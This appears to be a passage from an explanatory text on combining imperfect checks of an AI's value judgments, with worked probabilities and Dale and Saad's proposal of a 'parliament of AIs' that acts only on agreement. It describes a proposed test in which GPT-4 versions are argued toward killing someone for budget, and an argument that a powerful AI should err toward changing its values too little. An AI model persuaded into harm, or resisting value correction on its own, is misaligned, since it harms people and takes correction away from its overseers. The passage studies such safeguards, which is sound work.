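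### Combining imperfect checks

Researchers can get more from several weak checks than from one, provided that the checks fail in different ways.

| Check | Its main weakness | Weakness it shares with other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Members know little about life with AI | Spillover from users, which also affects new polls |
| Survey from before release | Facts and meanings may have changed | Prejudices of its time, which also appear in texts from the same years |
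| Old texts | Few kinds of people wrote them | Ideas that the AI learned from them and that living people inherited |
| New Deliberative Poll | Organisers choose the information | Participants' use of AI, which also affects new surveys |
| Consistency test | An AI can be consistently wrong | The researchers' own assumptions about which cases are alike |

Suppose three checks each independently flag 70% of the AI's mistakes and 30% of its right answers. The AI again gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The results depend on how many checks must flag an answer before the company investigates it.

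| Objections needed | Mistakes found, out of 200 | Right answers questioned, out of 800 | Share of investigations that find a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 195 | 526 | 27% |
| Two | 157 | 173 | 48% |
| Three | 69 | 22 | 76% |

Now suppose all three checks share the AI's error on 50 of its 200 mistakes, perhaps because nearly everyone who wrote or answered ignored the suffering of farm animals. Even if a single objection is enough, the company finds only 146 mistakes, because nobody objects to those 50. A fourth check with the same blind spot would not help, but a consistency test might if the AI treats a dog's pain as important and a pig's equal pain as trivial and can give no relevant difference.

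Dale and Saad suggest a similar arrangement for AI systems, a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that leads one member to a terrible conclusion should fail to convince another, so the parliament's mistakes would usually be failures to act, which people could correct later. As a test, they propose telling three versions of GPT-4 that the human belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing.

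However, three versions of the same model may not differ enough. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Dale and Saad also worry that members who debate before voting could fall into groupthink, and suggest having them reason and vote separately. Researchers who combine human checks should likewise collect each group's answers before any group sees the others'.

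The number of objections a company should require depends on what it will do next. One is enough to justify rereading the survey question or interviewing some people in the holdout. Blocking a change to the assistant's values should require more, because users get worse advice in the meantime if the change was an improvement. Dale and Saad argue that a powerful AI should err towards changing its values too little, since a mistaken change could be catastrophic while a delay is usually correctable. If the holdout, the old survey and the old texts all contain objections to a more lenient rule on promises, and for different reasons, the company should postpone the rule and set a date for deciding again, so that the delay doesn't make an old error permanent.
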